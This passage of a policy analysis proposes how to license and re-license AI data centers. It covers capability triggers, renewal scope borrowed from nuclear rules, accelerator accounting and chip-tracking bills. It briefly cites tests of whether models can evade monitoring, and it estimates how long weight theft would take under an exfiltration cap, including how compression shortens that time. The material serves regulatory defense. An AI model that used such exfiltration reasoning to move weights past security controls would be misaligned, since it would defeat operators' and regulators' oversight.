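| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 (0.876) | 137 | Yes | No |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found a similar pattern in open-weight reasoning models, whose scores at a fixed perplexity still rose about half as fast as the open-weight frontier. If the same held for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

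These objections are persuasive against using loss as the only limit, but less so against using it as one of several triggers. Kaplan observes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability, not an upper one, so a model with very low loss is probably capable, though one with higher loss may be too. If crossing either hypothetical limit triggered a review, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 would all get one. A false alarm would take up some of the regulator's time, whereas under a strict cap it could block a model.

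Loss is also more practical than benchmark scores because developers can track it during pretraining. A score for the finished model comes much later, when a thief may already have had months to steal the weights. Kaplan would add a capability score after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the results.

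Some companies already act on their own capability triggers. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and initially let only trusted testers use the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

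A capability trigger in a facility license could require something close to Anthropic's delay. Before a site trained or stored a model likely to cross a limit, the regulator would check whether the site's security was good enough for that model. The developer would have to share its forecasts and test results with the regulator, because a company that only rents out the chips usually can't make those forecasts or run those tests. The developer could also move the work to another site, so every licensed site would need the same condition.

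## What should a re-review cover, and what could carry forward?

Part 54, the reactor renewal rule, covers only parts that are both passive and long-lived. If Congress copied it for data centers, reviewers would check the cooling pipes for corrosion but skip the accelerators, because most of the equipment that makes a data center worth licensing is active, short-lived, or both.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade association, classifies more than 120 kinds of reactor equipment as passive or active in a table in its *Industry Guideline for Implementing the Requirements of 10 CFR Part 54* (Walters, 2000). Many of these kinds have an obvious counterpart in a data center. Every item in the table is assumed to be important enough to be in scope.

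| Data center item | Closest reactor entry | In the aging review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Structures | Yes | It doesn't move, and the owner keeps it |
| Cooling pipes | Service water piping | Yes | They can corrode unnoticed |
| Power and network cables | Cables and connections | Yes | Cracked insulation is hard to detect |
| Empty server racks | Racks and cabinets | Yes, unless replaced on a schedule | They hold equipment without moving |
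| Transformers | Transformers | No | They change the voltage, and tests reveal faults |
| Cooling pumps | Pumps | Casing only | The motor and impeller move |
| Servers | Computers | No | They change state as they work |
| Accelerators | Transistors and circuit boards | No | They change state, and the operator replaces them |
| Network switches | Communication equipment | No | They change state as they work |
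| Software | None | No | The review covers only physical equipment |

Under the guideline, a cable inside a switchgear cabinet counts as part of the switchgear. By the same logic, the review would cover the coolant pipe up to the server, but not the metal plate that draws heat off the chip, which would be excluded as part of the server.

Some of these classifications are debatable. New York State wanted the owner of Indian Point to have an aging program for its transformers, and the NRC's licensing board agreed that they were passive. The Commission overruled the board, according to the public radio station WAMC. NRC staff had held the same position as the Commission since a 1997 letter, because routine electrical tests show when a transformer is deteriorating. In that letter, the staff kept fuses in the review because a fuse can lose its ability to carry current without anyone noticing.

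Replacing accelerators whenever the market makes it worthwhile is a weak basis for exempting them, because eCFR's *§ 54.21 Contents of application* requires replacement based on a "qualified life or specified time period." An operator could write a six-year replacement schedule into its application, but it wouldn't need to, because the chips already count as active.

### Why the rule suits reactors and not data centers

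A reactor becomes dangerous when important equipment stops working. A replacement part does the same job as the old one, and the NRC's 1995 notice, which Walters reprints, describes repairs that "fully restore the condition to its original design basis".

Engineers test that assumption for electrical equipment that must work during an accident. Under 10 CFR 50.49, they age a sample until it resembles equipment at the end of its installed life, then expose it to accident conditions. If the sample passes, the owner has a sound basis for deciding how long identical equipment can stay in place.

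Upgrading a data center's chips can make the site more dangerous. If the operator replaces H100s with Rubin chips on the same power supply, the site's 8-bit computing capacity rises about fivefold, and the regulator's earlier findings may no longer apply. Only replacing an H100 with another H100 restores the approved condition. By contrast, a leaking cooling pipe may cause chips to overheat and shut down, which costs the operator money but rarely endangers anyone outside the site.

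### A scope based on what the license is for

For a compute rule, the NRC's method is more useful than its list of reactor parts. eCFR's *§ 54.4 Scope* starts from what safety equipment has to do, such as shutting the reactor down. A compute rule could likewise start from the purposes of the license, which are to ensure that the operator protects model weights from theft, tells the regulator how much computing the site can do and who uses it, and stops a job or isolates the site in an emergency.

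The re-review would cover anything the operator relies on for one of those tasks, and anything whose failure could defeat that task. Suppose the controller for the cooling pumps shares a network with the servers that store model weights. An intruder might get in through the controller, so the regulator should examine it, but can leave the cooling pipes out of the review.

Findings about the land, the building and the owner could carry forward unless something had changed. The operator would send a signed list of changes since the last review, with penalties for leaving any out. A new flood map would reopen the flood finding, and an addition to the building would reopen the building finding. The regulator would compare the current list of owners with the one it had approved.

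The regulator would reassess capacity, security, customer checks, record-keeping and incident response. It has to recount the accelerators because the installed hardware may have changed. It also has to repeat the customer checks, even if the operator still uses the same procedure, because the customers will have changed, and a procedure that worked for ten large customers may fail with two thousand small ones. Inspectors could sample customers and try to confirm independently who they are and who controls them.

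Inspectors could test the records by comparing a week of job logs with electricity meter readings. If a hall is idle according to the logs but draws 15 megawatts, the operator would need to explain the discrepancy.

Incident response needs a live exercise, because a written plan doesn't show whether staff can carry it out. The NRC's 1995 notice describes a similar test for reactors, typically required at least every 18 months, that simulates losing coolant and outside power at the same time. A data center's staff could be required to cut the right connections within a set time during a simulated theft.

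Software changes too often for a regulator to approve every update. Reviewers would do better to examine who can change the software, how quickly staff install security fixes, and whether the whole system withstands an attack.

### Security measures that lose value

The NRC left security out of reactor license renewals, reasoning in its 1995 notice that requirements such as physical protection are "not subject to physical aging processes". The same is true of a data center's security, but its defenses can become inadequate without any physical change, so computing needs a different rule.

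*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, sets out five security levels, defined by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report also lists 38 ways to get at the weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the building. Because each level depends on what attackers can do, a site can drop to a lower level as attackers improve, even if its locks, guards and software stay the same.

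One defense is to limit how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun using such limits. Suppose a site caps outgoing data at 10 megabits per second, and a thief wants a model with a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each:

1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ 10^7 bits per second ≈ 18.5 days

Weekly checks of outgoing traffic give staff at least two chances to notice the theft. But if the thief can compress the weights to 4 bits each with little loss of quality, the copy takes only about 4.6 days and could finish between two checks. The cap still works as the regulator approved it, but it protects the weights for only a quarter as long.

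Attacks can also get cheaper, as the $1,000 Firefox exploits showed.

A renewal should therefore include a new attempt to break in. The regulator could hire testers to steal a dummy file the size of a frontier model, using current tools and any methods the law allows. If they succeed, the operator knows what to fix. Their failure would be weaker evidence that the site is secure, since a foreign intelligence service would have more time, more money and fewer legal limits. The regulator would therefore also have to compare the site's defenses with what it knows about such attackers.

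### Where the old accelerators went

A hardware refresh can leave an operator with tens of thousands of working accelerators, enough to make another site powerful. At renewal, the operator should be able to account for every accelerator that left the facility. For each one sold or transferred, the operator's records would give the serial number, date, new owner and destination, and include a receipt from the recipient. For each one destroyed, they would include a certificate from the recycler.

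The records should also cover the servers' storage drives. An accelerator's main memory empties when the power goes off, but a drive can keep a copy of a model's weights for years. The operator would have to show that someone had wiped or destroyed each drive before it left the facility.

Large sales should be fairly easy to follow. Princeton CITP points out that a buyer of used H100s also needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, so the likely buyers are mostly companies that already own such chips. If both seller and buyer hold licenses, the regulator can match the seller's list against the buyer's. Small lots are harder to follow, because a buyer below the licensing threshold would have no license and could resell the chips without telling anyone. Requiring every later owner to report would put a small laboratory with eight old chips under federal supervision. A reasonable compromise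 would require the licensed seller to identify the first buyer, and require reports on later resales only for lots of more than about 1,000 chips.

Existing export controls apply when chips go abroad, and Congress is considering stronger tracking. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news report posted by Senator Banks's office, reported that the act was going into the Senate's annual defense bill. Lawmakers were still considering adding it in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*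 (2026).

The Chip Security Act would do little to track sales within the United States. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which covers chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". An operator in Virginia could sell its old H100s to a company in Ohio without triggering the requirement.

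The Commerce Department could verify a chip's location in several ways, including inspections, company statements and signals from the chip itself. The last method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away, because neither the message nor the reply can travel faster than light. That could show that a chip probably hasn't reached China, but not whether it has moved to a warehouse across town, so a domestic regulator would still need serial numbers and receipts.

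The industry disagrees about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said representatives of Nvidia, an association member, had told him privately that the company could do it. According to Newsroom America, the representatives never put that in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it.

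PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* reports that the Senate version of the bill would require built-in location verification within 180 days, while the House committee's version would allow a year and a wider choice of methods. The Senate version would also have the Commerce Department study ways to prevent tampering and to verify what a chip is computing. Workload verification would be especially useful at renewal, because inspectors could check the operator's job logs against evidence from the chips. But neither location nor workload verification would let a regulator turn off a missing chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill doesn't require a kill switch.

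Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward people who tell BIS about illegal chip exports. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to Senator Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A facility regulator could offer similar rewards, since an employee who loads the trucks may know more than the official records show.

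Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which gives a company time to hide evidence. Renewals have the same weakness because the operator knows the date years in advance. It could borrow chips to make up a shortfall in the count, then return them. The regulator should therefore do some unannounced counts between renewals.

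### A site that replaces 60% of its accelerators

Suppose a site has five equal halls, each with 14,000 H100s, and a five-year license that will soon expire. The operator has emptied three halls and plans to put 8,000 Rubin chips in each, using about the same power as before. The regulator considers the refit and the renewal together, before anyone switches on the new chips. In 8-bit arithmetic, the site's capacity would be:

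before: 70,000 × 2 × 10^15 = 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s

after: (28,000 × 2 × 10^15) + (24,000 × 1.75 × 10^16) ≈ 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s

The site would have about a quarter fewer chips but 3.4 times the capacity.

The operator also has to account for the chips that failed. At the rate recorded for Delta's H100s, technicians would have replaced about 2,900 over the five years. The full count is:

70,000 original + 2,900 spares + 24,000 new − 2,900 failed − 42,000 retired = 52,000

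| Subject | What the operator submits | What inspectors do | What carries forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | A signed list of changes | Visit the three rebuilt halls | Findings on flooding, the structure and the other two halls |
| Ownership | A current list of owners | Compare it with the approved list | The earlier finding, if the lists match |
| Power and cooling | Plans for the new cooling system | Test whether intruders could enter through its controls | Findings on the substation |
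| Accelerators | Model, serial number and location of all 52,000 | Check a random sample | Serial numbers of the remaining H100s |
| Removed chips | Destinations of all 44,900 | Contact a sample of buyers and recyclers | Entries confirmed by earlier checks |
| Security | An updated analysis of likely attackers | Try to steal a dummy model | Building plans, but no finding that security is adequate |
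| Customers and job records | Customer files and job logs | Recheck a sample and compare logs with power use | Nothing |
| Incident response | A log of incidents and repairs | Run an unannounced exercise | Nothing |

Inspectors wouldn't need to find all 52,000 chips. If 1% of the entries were false, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

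That check would find chips missing from the racks but not chips the operator hadn't declared. To look for those, inspectors would also choose racks at random and compare their contents with the list.

Even a small gap in the removal records could matter. If the operator couldn't account for 1% of the 42,000 retired H100s, those 420 chips would be enough for four sites at ControlAI's proposed licensing threshold.

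If the regulator had already approved the Rubin chips in a separate hardware review, renewal would need only a recount and a check that security was still adequate. An operator that hadn't changed any chips would still face the break-in test and the customer checks.

### Would every renewal become a full relicensing?

Operators could reasonably object that this list includes the hardest parts of a first application. Reusing a twenty-year-old flood study would save them less work than skipping a security test. If a site had changed its owner, chips and main customers, renewal would be close to a full relicensing, and it should be, because the regulator would be reviewing a very different operation.

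Carrying findings forward could save time at other sites. If it cut the average review from a year to eight months, a regulator with 60 sites and five-year licenses would have eight reviews under way at once instead of 12. The regulator could save more time by accepting recent work, such as a break-in test that independent testers had carried out under its rules in the past year.

A bigger risk is that reviewers keep adding topics. To avoid the vagueness of the NRC's first renewal rule, a compute rule should list the subjects that reviewers re-examine and require a written reason before they reopen anything else. It could start with a broad list and shorten it after a few rounds of renewals. In its 1995 notice, the NRC likewise left open the possibility of narrowing its review further as it gained experience.

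### Could carry-forward preserve early mistakes?

The first regulators of compute facilities will make some wrong findings, and these can stand for decades if nobody re-examines them. The NRC has some evidence that its earlier decisions held up. It reviewed 139 safety issues that it had closed by October 1990 without ordering changes at existing plants, to see whether another twenty years of operation might change the result. Only three seemed worth re-examining. The NRC confirmed its decision on two and was already reconsidering the third for other reasons.

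That exercise tested whether a longer operating life would change the answer, not whether the original answer was right. At a data center, the chips, customers and attackers can all change between reviews, so the NRC's result is weak evidence that findings can safely be carried forward there.

A compute regulator could look for mistakes by choosing one carried-forward finding at random in each renewal and redoing it from scratch. Suppose each site has ten such findings, and the regulator made the same mistake in one of them at every site. With 12 renewals a year, the chance of selecting that finding at least once in the first year is:

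1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72

The regulator could then correct it everywhere. The method is much less likely to find a mistake at a single site, because that site would have a one-in-ten chance of selection every five years. That is a good reason to make the first renewal a full review and start carry-forward at the second.

Inspectors should also look at the site itself when they redo a finding. In 1995 New Jersey asked the NRC to make reactor owners check the actual condition of their equipment at year 40. The NRC replied that a one-time inspection would be a logical starting point, but it didn't require one. If a data center's original approval relied on a drawing that left out a second entrance, checking the same drawing again wouldn't reveal that entrance.

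Outsiders may spot mistakes that inspectors overlook, but this helps only if the rules let them raise the issue. At Indian Point, the environmental group Clearwater argued that the plant's emergency planning didn't adequately consider poor and minority communities. The licensing board upheld its challenge, but the Commission ruled that emergency planning was an ongoing activity and didn't belong in a renewal case, WAMC reported. A compute rule could instead let anyone with specific new evidence ask to reopen a carried-forward finding, and require a written answer. That would work better for ownership and flood risk than for security, where most of the evidence would be secret.
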